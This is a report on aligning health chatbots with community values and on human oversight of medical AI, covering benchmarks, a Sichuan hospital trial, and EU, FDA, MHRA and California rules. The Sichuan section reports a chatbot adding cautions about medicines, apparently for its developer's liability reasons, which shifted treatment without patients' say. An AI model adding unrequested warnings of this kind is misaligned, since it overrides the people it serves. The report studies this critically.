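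AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* reports that 90% of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags receive timely hospital care. If that holds up, it is an impressive rate of follow-up. But the figure doesn't cover dangerous messages the system failed to flag, so it would leave out a mother whose message about bleeding got a routine answer.

A model has to be adapted again for each place. eHealth Africa reports that Jacaranda extended its model to Hausa and Yoruba for a planned pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano State, Nigeria. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, trained its own maternal health and vaccination models on guidance from international and Nigerian health bodies and on anonymised chatbot conversations. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) had licensed Nigerian physicians judge the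 answers without knowing which model produced them. This blinding matters because six of the paper's authors work for HelpMum.

Local people also have to be able to oversee the result. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries. They said that each place defines fairness for itself, and they described a shortage of people trained in AI ethics and governance, which leaves projects dependent on foreign experts. So a country could have a model that works in its languages but still depend on outsiders to decide whether it behaves well.

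### Scoring rubrics and HealthBench

Developers work towards what they measure, so a company's scoring system can shape other developers' models if it is widely used. OpenAI released one for health, HealthBench, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench contains 48,562 scoring criteria and 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and some from people trying to make models fail.

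The model being tested writes a reply to the last message in a conversation. Physicians have written a rubric for that conversation, with points for content the reply should contain and deductions for content it should avoid. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same method to Google's AI search summaries and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check each criterion in a separate request. OpenAI also collected 60,896 grades from physicians, so researchers can test how well an automatic grader's judgments match the physicians' own.

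Deciding how many points each criterion is worth also involves a value judgment. For the woman with a tight chest on a Sunday night, an invented rubric might give 10 points for telling her to seek emergency care, 5 for asking how long the tightness has lasted and 5 for plain language. A plain reply that tells her to seek emergency care without asking the question scores 15 out of 20, while a plain reply that only asks the question scores 10. If the physicians had given 10 points to the question and 5 to the emergency advice, the scores would swap. In setting the points, the physicians make a choice similar to the clinic's choice between cautious and less cautious chatbot settings.

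*Does the Citation Matter?* includes an analysis that isolates advice to seek care by removing every criterion about it. A community two hours from a hospital might want to adjust those criteria rather than remove them.

HealthBench exposed a weakness that averages can hide. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the leading models of early 2025 had doubled their average scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower, and that they were unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing context. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports the company's more favourable claim. That claim means that the models' written answers met more of the benchmark's criteria than doctors' answers did. The score does not measure patients' health.

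Physicians from 60 countries, not patients, wrote HealthBench's criteria. The group is diverse in many ways, but all its members belong to one profession. The benchmark's successor, HealthBench Professional, is further removed from patients because clinicians supply the questions as well as the standard. According to *MDIA* (2026), it keeps 525 cases from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a model. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses HealthBench Professional's length-adjusted score because the length of an answer can affect automatic grading. *MDIA* also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a benchmark's provider sells models, and says that the scores can't replace clinical trials.

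Translating a rubric for a new community doesn't by itself give that community a say in its criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) had clinicians in Japan review and edit localised criteria that a language model had drafted. Their review can catch advice that doesn't fit Japanese practice, but clinicians still decide what fits.

In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in China about using generative AI. Based on the interviews, they chose to evaluate the AI's answers for accuracy, safety, clarity, integrity and practicality. Seven physicians then picked which of the patients' questions to use and scored the answers. All seven had doctorates, while five of the patients had no formal education. The physicians were the right people to judge accuracy, but the team could have asked the patients to judge clarity.

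### Testing for more than one view

A rubric usually rewards one kind of good answer, which is awkward where reasonable people disagree. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested whether models could represent several views on health. They collected 13,601 short descriptions of situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions from existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas, and used them to test three abilities:

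- *Covering the range of views.* An answer about refusing vaccination should mention health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.
- *Taking a given view.* If the user specifies a value or background, the answer should reflect it.
- *Matching a population.* Over many answers, the model's choices should split roughly as people's choices do in a given country.

Gemma-7B, a small Google model, had the best result on the first test, covering 40.6% of the listed values when instructed to be pluralistic. Simply asking for several perspectives worked better than a more elaborate method in which separately trained "community" models feed into a main one.

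The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current systems perform. The measure also favours longer answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to mention a value. The questions are all in English, and people who checked a tenth of them judged only about 80% of that sample to be about health. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) reuses the data and the three tests with a newer method.

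Even a perfect score would not settle how a service should behave. If a tenth of a country rejects vaccination, few people would want its health chatbot to advise against vaccines one time in ten. A triage system can describe five views on whether to call an ambulance, but it has to either call one or not. Pluralism helps most when the patient decides, as in the growth hormone case, where the answer could set out what each party cares about. A rule for sending people to hospital needs a single threshold, which a community has to choose some other way.

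### Guardrails that reflect a developer's aims

A health service that installs a model also takes on choices its developer made for other reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured the effects such choices can have in a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. A start-up had adapted a general-purpose LLM into a chatbot for patients to consult before their appointment.

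The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers first randomly assigned two-thirds of the 179 physicians to a group whose patients might get the chatbot. Among appointments with those physicians, they then randomly chose which patients received a link. This design let them compare patients of the same physician. They could also check whether physicians changed how they treated their other patients, and they found no sign of this.

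Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. The chatbot gave cautions far more often about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines, 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them with no caution 94.5% of the time. It also tended to raise these subjects itself, mentioning general medicines in 58.9% of its replies, while patients mentioned them in 11.4% of their turns.

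Treatment then moved in the same direction. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from an average of 23%. Most of them never opened the chatbot, so the estimated effect on those who did was much larger. They were an estimated 27 points less likely to receive a prescription and 16 points more likely to have a test. The changes occurred mainly among physicians who said they were open to patients' own information. Total spending did not change detectably.

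Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. A company may face a lawsuit if it recommends a drug that harms someone, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. The researchers also gave the patients' opening messages to six other models. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but the figure for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. If the caution came only from medical evidence, developers would probably agree more closely.

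The experiment provides strong evidence that access to this chatbot changed care, but weaker evidence about why. No group of patients received a version with different guardrails, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the guardrails from that of consulting any chatbot. Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a cause, and a careful doctor might also respond to such messages by suggesting a test before a drug.

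The change may have been good for patients, since antibiotic overuse is well documented in the country where the hospital works, but the chatbot's users had no say in it. A developer's legal worries, a start-up's adaptation and a hospital's decision to offer the link together changed treatment for people who had only asked what was wrong with them. The hospital could have detected the change beforehand by running a few hundred typical questions through the chatbot and counting its warnings. It could then have asked patients and doctors whether they wanted the change.

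### What a buyer can require

A clinic that rents a model usually can't retrain it or rewrite the developer's specification, but it can decline to buy or make the purchase conditional on certain terms. For the residents who chose the cautious chatbot setting, the most useful terms would give the clinic control of that setting, notice before any update, access to conversation records and the right to rerun its own tests before an update reaches patients. Without such terms, a change by the supplier could undo the residents' choice.

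A contract also determines what people can check later. If it treats the system's instructions as a trade secret, the clinic's staff and residents can't tell whether a change in the chatbot's behaviour came from the model, the instructions or the patients. Small clinics have little bargaining power over a large developer, so a national health service or a group of buyers is more likely to get terms that allow these checks.

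### Alignment plausibility

A community's values could be adopted at one of these stages and lost at the next, so Williams and colleagues propose that developers account for every stage. Their model is how society supervises therapists, who have codes of ethics, long training in applying them, and a supervisor who watches their practice over time. For an AI system, the equivalents are specified values, training that embeds those values, and oversight that detects gradual drift away from them in use.

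They use "alignment plausibility" to mean a structured demonstration that all three are consistent with good outcomes. The name comes from biological plausibility, the argument a manufacturer makes that its device works through a known mechanism. For instance, the maker of a cuffless blood pressure monitor might show how its light signals track blood flow. A chatbot's developer would have to explain why people should expect the system to behave well for a stated use and population, and support the explanation with evidence from before and after release.

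The worked example is a fictional therapy product called TheraGPT. Its developer makes one claim for each level, backs each claim with methods and tests, and revises the values or the training when oversight finds a problem. The developer argues that people can trust the system to behave well even though it is capable of harm. A developer can't argue that a therapy chatbot is incapable of harmful replies, and filters that check single messages will miss harms such as dependency, which build up over months.

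The proposal's main strength is that it makes the steps between a value and the working system visible. In constitutional AI, for example, a model judges whether answers fit the constitution, and a "reward" model then learns to imitate those judgements. Each is a stand-in for the intended value. Williams and colleagues warn that if commercial incentives shaped the judging model, alignment is in effect supervising itself. A developer who had to document every step would at least have to address this.

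But Williams and colleagues also describe the three claims as together sufficient for trust, while conceding that the science needed to measure alignment is not yet as deep as physiology. These two positions are in tension. Many plausible treatments have failed in trials, and a chatbot backed by a well-argued case could fail in the same way. It seems safer to require alignment plausibility before a system is tested on patients under supervision than to accept it in place of that test. Williams and colleagues also leave the choice of metrics mainly to developers, with regulators setting minimum expectations, so a community would need a way to influence those minimums.

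### Can professional codes stand in for community values?

Williams and colleagues have good reason to want the specified values to start from professional codes. General principles such as "be helpful" don't specify that a chatbot should withhold reassurance from an anxious person when it would feed the anxiety. Therapeutic codes and frameworks already favour long-term wellbeing over immediate comfort, autonomy over dependency and honesty over agreement. They are also based on long experience of harm, which a group of residents who have attended three workshops may not have.

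Codes are much less help with choices between groups of patients. A duty to put the patient first doesn't settle whether a clinic should accept 50 more needless hospital trips to find one more emergency, because either choice is worse for some patients. The physicians Chandak and colleagues tested often disagreed about value-laden cases, even though they share much the same codes. Codes are also written for readers with the professional judgement to know when a rule doesn't fit a particular patient.

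Professions and the public sometimes want different things. Doctors and patients differ on who should be held responsible for an AI's error, and a code of conduct does not make the profession's view of its own liability right.

Williams and colleagues accept part of this. They want professions and people with lived experience of mental illness to develop a "clinical constitution" together, with room for different cultures and therapeutic approaches. Codes could sensibly set the minimum, such as honesty, confidentiality and not encouraging dependency, while the community decides what the codes leave open.

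There have been few attempts to build a community's values into a working system, and the choice of participants matters from the start. CHAI's *Ensuring Health AI Supports Human Flourishing* (2025) announced a working group of ethicists, religious leaders, technologists and health professionals to develop a framework for aligning health AI with individual values. It invited the broader community to join, but its list of members did not name patients.

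### One sentence, worked through

Suppose the residents around the invented clinic agree on one sentence: "A person must decide when the stakes are high." The clinic's chatbot handles a hypothetical 1,000 conversations a week, and the staff have to turn the sentence into something it can follow.

| Step | What the clinic writes |
|---|---|
| Definition | Stakes are high if a wrong answer could lead to death, lasting injury or an emergency admission within seven days |
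| Escalation rule | Pass the conversation to a nurse if the patient mentions any of 30 listed symptoms or asks for a person. The nurse replies within ten minutes |
| Test set | 300 past conversations, of which nurses and residents label 100 as high-stakes |
| Pass mark | The system must escalate at least 95 of the 100 |
| Figure to monitor | Missed high-stakes cases in a weekly sample of 100 conversations that stayed with the chatbot |

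The definition covers only physical danger over a week, but a man asking whether to stop his dying mother's treatment may think the stakes are as high as they can be, and so may a carer who will lose her job if she takes another day off. The clinic could add a list of subjects that always go to a person, though this would mean more work for the nurse.

The escalation rule checks for words that tend to accompany danger, such as "chest pain", so it can miss a frightened person who writes "feel odd, can't settle". The residents also said that a person must *decide*, but the rule only requires a nurse to *reply*. If the chatbot has already drafted the reply and the nurse has 30 seconds to approve it, the clinic has followed the rule without doing what the residents asked.

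Staffing also affects the list. If the rule escalates 200 conversations a week and each takes six minutes to review, the nurse needs 20 hours a week. A clinic with only ten hours available will be tempted to shorten the list. If it does, its budget will have changed what counts as high stakes.

To build the test set, the clinic has to decide what the right answer was in each past conversation. It could borrow two rules from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026): each criterion describes a single expected or forbidden behaviour, and physicians with a direct conflict of interest take no part in final rulings. People will still disagree. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians judged the same answers against the same criteria, and their agreement averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

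A pass mark needs agreed answers, but dropping the conversations on which the labellers split removes the cases where values matter most. Chandak and colleagues built their dilemmas around such cases, requiring that neither option be obviously inferior and that the tension come from values rather than a dispute about what works. The clinic could keep a separate set of dilemmas like these, without a pass mark, and show the residents how the chatbot handles them.

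Under this pass mark, "must" means "at least 95 times in 100". Some allowance is unavoidable, but the residents should know about it. The test is also imprecise, because a system that escalates 95 of 100 cases could have a true rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If five of the 100 conversations came from people with a learning disability, the system could miss all five and still pass. The clinic would need more such cases and a separate pass mark for them.

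A clinic can easily score whether a conversation reached the nurse. It is harder to score the quality of what the chatbot told the patient during the wait, and the result depends on who does the scoring. *MedRealMM* (2026) found that physicians scored answers about 7 points higher out of 100 than language models did using the same rubrics. If the pass mark is 60, an answer that a model scores at 56 might pass when a physician scores it.

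The last step often misses rare events. Suppose that 60 of the week's 1,000 conversations are high-stakes, and the system escalates 57 of them along with 143 others. That leaves three missed cases among the 800 conversations that stayed with the chatbot. A reviewer who reads a random 100 of those 800 will find none of the missed cases in about two-thirds of weeks. If an update makes the system worse, so that it misses nine a week, the reviewer will still find none in about 30% of weeks. Over eight weeks, she could expect to find nine missed cases instead of three, which should raise concern, but by then the system will have missed 48 more high-stakes conversations than it would have without the update. Reading more conversations would shorten the delay. The clinic could also use a language model to search them, though that model would make mistakes too.

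The residents could reduce some of these losses by staying involved after they write their sentence. With a little help, they can label test conversations, and where their labels differ from the nurses', the clinic learns something it would not learn by asking either group about "high stakes" in general. For example, the nurses might mark a question about swollen ankles as routine, while several residents mark it as high-stakes because the patient lives alone.

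## Which forms of human oversight are proposed or required, and who carries them out?

The invented clinic's chatbot passes some conversations to a nurse and answers the rest itself. The clinic could instead have a nurse approve every answer, or let the chatbot answer everyone and check a few conversations afterwards. A system can also move from one arrangement to another. In October 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Nolla Health scores photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne medicine. According to *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an article by the US law firm Holland & Knight, physicians review every prescription in the first phase but only a sample of at least 10% by the final phase.

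The table lists seven forms of oversight, starting with the one closest to the patient. The times are rough.

| Form | Who oversees | What they see | What they can change | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | The clinician using the tool | One draft, usually beside the patient's record | That draft | Before it takes effect | A doctor corrects an ambient scribe's note before saving it |
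| Delayed sign-off | A clinician working through a batch | Outputs that have already taken effect | Later care for the same patients | Hours or days | Hypothetical: a doctor signs each evening for the day's automatic renewals |
| Escalation of flagged cases | A nurse or doctor on call | Only the cases the system passes on | The reply and the next step in care | Minutes or hours | PROMPTS in Kenya, where nurses join conversations the system flags as risky |
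| Audit of a sample | A clinician or quality team | A fraction of past outputs | The system's rules, and care for patients they can still reach | Days or weeks | Nolla Health's planned final phase |
| Hospital AI committee | Clinicians, managers and technical staff, sometimes patients | Test results, incident reports and totals | Whether and how the hospital uses the tool | Weeks or months | NHS safety officers do part of this job for scribes |
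| Developer's own monitoring | The company's staff | Records from many customers, if contracts allow | The model itself, for every customer | Hours to months | Jacaranda, which developed PROMPTS and largely runs it |
| Regulator | A public body | What companies submit, plus incident reports | Whether and on what terms a company can sell the product | Months or years | The MHRA's 2026 guidance on ambient scribes |

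### What each overseer can see

Approval of each output is the only form of oversight in which a person checks every output before it reaches a patient. Escalation provides this check for some patients, as long as the chatbot waits for the nurse before it answers. Under delayed sign-off, a patient may already have taken the first tablet when the doctor finds the mistake. Holland & Knight warns companies that review may not give meaningful protection if it is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation.

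People close to the patient can miss problems that appear only across many answers. A doctor who approved the Sichuan hospital chatbot's answers one at a time might have found each suggested test reasonable and never noticed the overall shift from medicines to tests. A hospital committee or the developer, looking at many answers together, could have noticed it.

Communities also care about many things that can only be measured across a large number of conversations. Residents may want to know how many needless hospital trips a chatbot causes for each emergency it finds, or whether people who speak little English get worse answers. A nurse can't judge either from a single conversation, so residents need overseers who look at many, even though these overseers are further from the patient and slower to act.

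Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, combine close and distant oversight in a prototype that writes instructions for taking medicines. Its intended readers include people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. An LLM drafts the instructions, and automated checks then look for three kinds of problem:

- The text is too hard to read for this patient.
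- The text contradicts the recorded dose, timing or way of taking the medicine.
- A safety warning is missing.

If the checks find a problem, the system holds the text until a person has reviewed it. Reviewers can edit or reject it, and they record their reasons. A supervisor monitors how often the system escalates texts, and for which patients and medicines, but doesn't read every text. If reviewers keep correcting the same fault, the supervisor's team can change the thresholds or the LLM's instructions. Patients also play a small part in the daily checking by rating how easy the text is to understand.

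Jerry and colleagues built this pipeline but report no user study, so they can't say how many faulty instructions the checks would miss. They treat the automated scores only as warnings, because a good readability score doesn't prove that a reader with a learning disability will understand the text. However, texts with good scores still go out without anyone reading them first.

### Hospital AI committees

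A hospital committee decides which tools staff may use, for which patients and under what conditions, and can withdraw a tool. In the invented clinic, a committee would be the obvious place to choose between the cautious and less cautious chatbot settings, and therefore to give residents a vote.

Committees need local evidence, which is hard to get. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) summarises a report by experts brought together by the medical journal JAMA. According to the report, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might work perfectly in one hospital and fail in another because the staffing or workflow differs. Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says in the report that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. This is a sweeping claim from October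 2025, but if it is even roughly right, many committees approve tools that they can't properly check afterwards. The experts also found that hospitals and developers have little motivation to run rigorous evaluations or share the results.

Earlier NHS guidance in England required organisations introducing an AI scribe to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer to oversee the process, according to *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. One officer is easier to hold responsible than a committee, but is less likely to know the software, the wards and the patients equally well.

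Smaller providers could use checks that others have developed. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK Commission wants health departments to develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for a particular product. Providers would share their methods and risk controls, and could consult a collection of what others had tried.

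The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance covers large multimodal models, which are generative systems that can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. It recommends, without binding any government, that governments require independent third parties to audit these models after release when organisations deploy them on a large scale. The auditors would publish their results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. An auditor who draws on many hospitals could measure how well a chatbot serves deaf people, which a hospital that treats 40 deaf patients a year can't do on its own.

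### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a whole article on human oversight, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Developers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
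- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

The developer must build oversight measures into the system, specify which measures the organisation using it is to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, so a triage chatbot should need more oversight than a tool that books appointments.

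Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do but sets no standard for how often they succeed. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse a stop button, a training session on automation bias and 20 seconds for each message. The article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, so a regulator could argue that 20 seconds is too short, but the text gives no figure that would settle the question. Article 14 specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, and not for systems that make diagnoses. At least two competent people must usually confirm a biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it.

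Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, another law firm's analysis. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this category. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the system is a medical device, including emergency patient triage.

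These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the listed stand-alone uses must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing reports that lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards and guidance weren't ready.

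Article 14 may also change before it applies to devices. The Omnibus agreement allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. A separate December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act a small role.

### Whether a clinician can check the basis

In the US, the duties on a developer depend heavily on whether its software is a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads that law. The guidance isn't binding. According to the FDA (2026), software must meet all four of these criteria to stay outside device regulation:

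1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

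To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software show the clinician any relevant gaps in the patient's information.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the criterion works. A tool that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies isn't a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A tool that ranks depression treatments using a similar database is a device because it does neither, even though its advice might be equally good.

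The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency notes that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, and so is a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on an otherwise similar tool that estimates longer-term risk.

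This is a stricter standard of review than a signature, because the software has to make checking possible. But the criterion doesn't require anyone to check. The cancer tool still won't count as a device if a doctor uses it every day without ever opening one of the study reports.

LLMs fit the fourth criterion awkwardly. The FDA's examples of software that meets it apply a guideline, search a database of studies or compare a patient's step count over time, so each has a definite basis to show. An LLM can give references for a doctor to check, but its explanation of how they led to the recommendation may not give the real basis.

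Software that gives a single specific answer normally fails the third criterion. In its 2026 guidance, however, the FDA says it won't enforce device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that drafts a radiology report, including a recommended diagnosis, from the radiologist's own findings, for a professional to revise and finalise. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the change as part of a more hands-off policy that lets companies sell more products without prior FDA review.

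### Ambient scribes in the UK

The UK regulator drew a similar line for ambient scribes in July 2026. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, or drafts a letter about it, for a clinician to review. It can also suggest clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud without becoming a device. If it suggests a diagnosis of its own, it is a device, even if a doctor reviews every suggestion.

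Whether a product is a medical device depends on its maker's claims as well as on what the software does. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises becomes a device because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. A disclaimer that a product isn't for diagnosis doesn't prevent this if the sales material implies otherwise. Manufacturers must also reconsider whether a product is a device each time they change the product.

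Clinician review therefore doesn't determine whether a scribe is legally a device, but all five of the MHRA's examples of scribes that aren't devices assume that a clinician reviews the output. By contrast, one product that the MHRA treats as a device saves its notes without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them.

The guidance relaxed the earlier position. Under NHS guidance summarised by Burges Salmon, a scribe would count as a medical device if it produced summaries that clinicians used for medical purposes. Suppliers had to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join an NHS list of scribe suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*.

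The change removed less outside checking than it may seem, because makers of most Class I devices declare for themselves that they meet the rules. The UK Commission found that this leaves a limited understanding of such products' risks and benefits. But makers of simple scribes no longer have the continuing legal duties that device law imposes, such as reporting serious incidents to the regulator. NHS England still publishes standards for suppliers and *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* for organisations that adopt them.

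BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. They have a point, because a doctor who checks a note against her memory of the consultation still can't tell from that one note how often the product leaves something out, or whether it does worse with some accents.

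### California's two laws

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must come at the start and end of a phone call and stay on screen throughout a video.

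California Health and Safety Code *Section § 1339.75* exempts a message from both duties if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. Legislators added this exemption before passing the bill (Medical Board of California, 2024). It would cover the reply to the invented patient with swollen ankles, because a nurse read the draft and changed a line. The clinic wouldn't have to tell the patient that an LLM wrote most of the reply or explain how to reach a person.

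AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, concerns clinical decisions. Its wording became weaker on the way. In the April version, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), clinics and hospitals had to ensure two things: that nobody based a clinical decision solely on the output of a decision support system, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. The Medical Board of California describes a softer duty in the July version, which was to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* gives the same duty for the signed law. (Holland & Knight summarises the law as requiring professionals to exercise judgement, which is closer to the April version.)

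Suppose an AI system advises sending a patient home, and a doctor approves the advice without thinking about it. Her hospital would have broken the law under the April version, but it has probably complied with the final version if it gave her the time, information and authority to disagree.

The weaker duty may be more practical, since a hospital controls a doctor's workload and authority but can't see what she is thinking. It would also give the Medical Board something to inspect. But a hospital could treat a line in its policy manual as a reasonable step, and that phrase will mean little until regulators or courts apply it.

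According to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California's bills, AB 1979 also bans using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Licensing boards can seek court orders against violations. The ban would seem to rule out the kind of unsupervised prescription renewal that Utah is piloting.

### What a reviewer's presence is worth

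Several of these rules ease a developer's or clinic's duties when a clinician reviews the output or can review it. The EU has a similar rule for published text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that organisations must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review or editorial control. Such text could include a hospital's advice about a measles outbreak.

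| Rule | With a reviewer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Software can stay outside device regulation if a professional can check the basis for its advice | The software is a device |
| MHRA guidance on scribes | A scribe that drafts notes for review isn't a device | A product that saves notes and orders tests by itself is a device |
| California's AB 3030 | No disclaimer or contact instructions | Both |
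| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No label on published text | A label |

(The two UK products differ in more than review, since one of them also makes medical decisions.)

A reviewer can therefore save a company or clinic money even if she never corrects anything, because none of the four rules depends on what share of the system's errors she notices. A California clinic that sends 300 AI-drafted messages a day would need 100 minutes of nurse time if each review took 20 seconds, and ten hours if each took two minutes. AB 3030 sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the clinic to find out what the nurse misses, so a clinic that wants the exemption has a reason to choose the faster review.

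Developers have a better incentive when the condition for avoiding regulation applies to the product. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's advice to developers, recommends that those who want to remain outside device regulation invest in labelling and in interfaces that support independent clinical judgement. A company may show doctors its sources in order to avoid regulation, but the doctors still get to see them.

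Relying on reviewers can also make their job harder. When a product isn't a medical device, its maker doesn't have to give a regulator evidence about its errors, so the reviewer may not know what to look for. The MHRA's rule on advertising could also discourage some research on whether scribes improve patient outcomes. A maker that advertises evidence of such an improvement may have its scribe classed as a medical device, so it would be safer commercially to advertise the hours the scribe saves.

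A developer whose system harms a patient can try to avoid blame by arguing that a professional should have overridden it. A California bill, *CA AB2575*, would stop developers and health care organisations from escaping liability by pointing to a professional's failure to override a decision support system. The UK Commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers state which risks each side controls, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after a system goes into use. Both proposals would give developers and hospitals more reason to care whether reviewers can realistically catch errors.

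### The case for relying on reviewers

The simplest argument for these rules is that they speed up adoption. In Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, says that a clear line will help health services adopt lower-risk tools faster and so cut administrative work. Slow approval is bad for patients as well as companies, because doctors who spend their evenings typing notes see fewer patients or are tired when they see them.

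Review also covers model updates, because a clinician who reads a draft is checking the version that produced it. This matters because a generative model can change daily, as Handler points out. Tests done before release can't check later versions, though they can reveal rare errors that one clinician would never see.

Reliance on clinicians also has a long history. Doctors use textbooks and published studies that no device regulator has approved, and they are legally expected to judge what they read. The MHRA makes this comparison when it notes that software for displaying medical texts isn't a device. The comparison is weaker for an LLM because thousands of doctors read the same textbook page and can report its mistakes, whereas only one doctor may ever see a summary written by an LLM.

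Professional accountability is another reason to keep a clinician involved. A medical board can investigate a doctor, require more training or take away her licence, and she knows this when she signs. National Nurses United, a US nurses' union that campaigned for AB 1979, argues that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside, and that companies want machines to overrule nurses. Hospitals also say they want clinicians in charge. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, argued on behalf of the hospital association that AI saves lives when hospitals use it "with clinicians at the forefront", but urged California legislators to vote against an earlier, stricter draft of the bill unless they amended it. The two sides disagreed about how much the law should require, and the association dropped its opposition after the amendments. Holding clinicians accountable is fair only if they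 have the time and information they need to refuse to sign.

The UK Commission's research found that patients, too, want a person involved, and a rule that rewards human review partly meets this wish. But some patients also want to talk to a person, and AB 3030 doesn't require a clinic to tell them how to reach a person if a nurse reviews its messages.

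## How well do human reviewers catch a generative system's errors?

Rules that ease a clinic's duties when a person reviews an AI system's output rely on that person to notice mistakes. Reviewers' detection rate is the share of the system's errors that they notice. Researchers usually measure this rate by planting errors in the output, so that they know which errors the reviewers should have found.

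### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues published a close match to everyday clinic work in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
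- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

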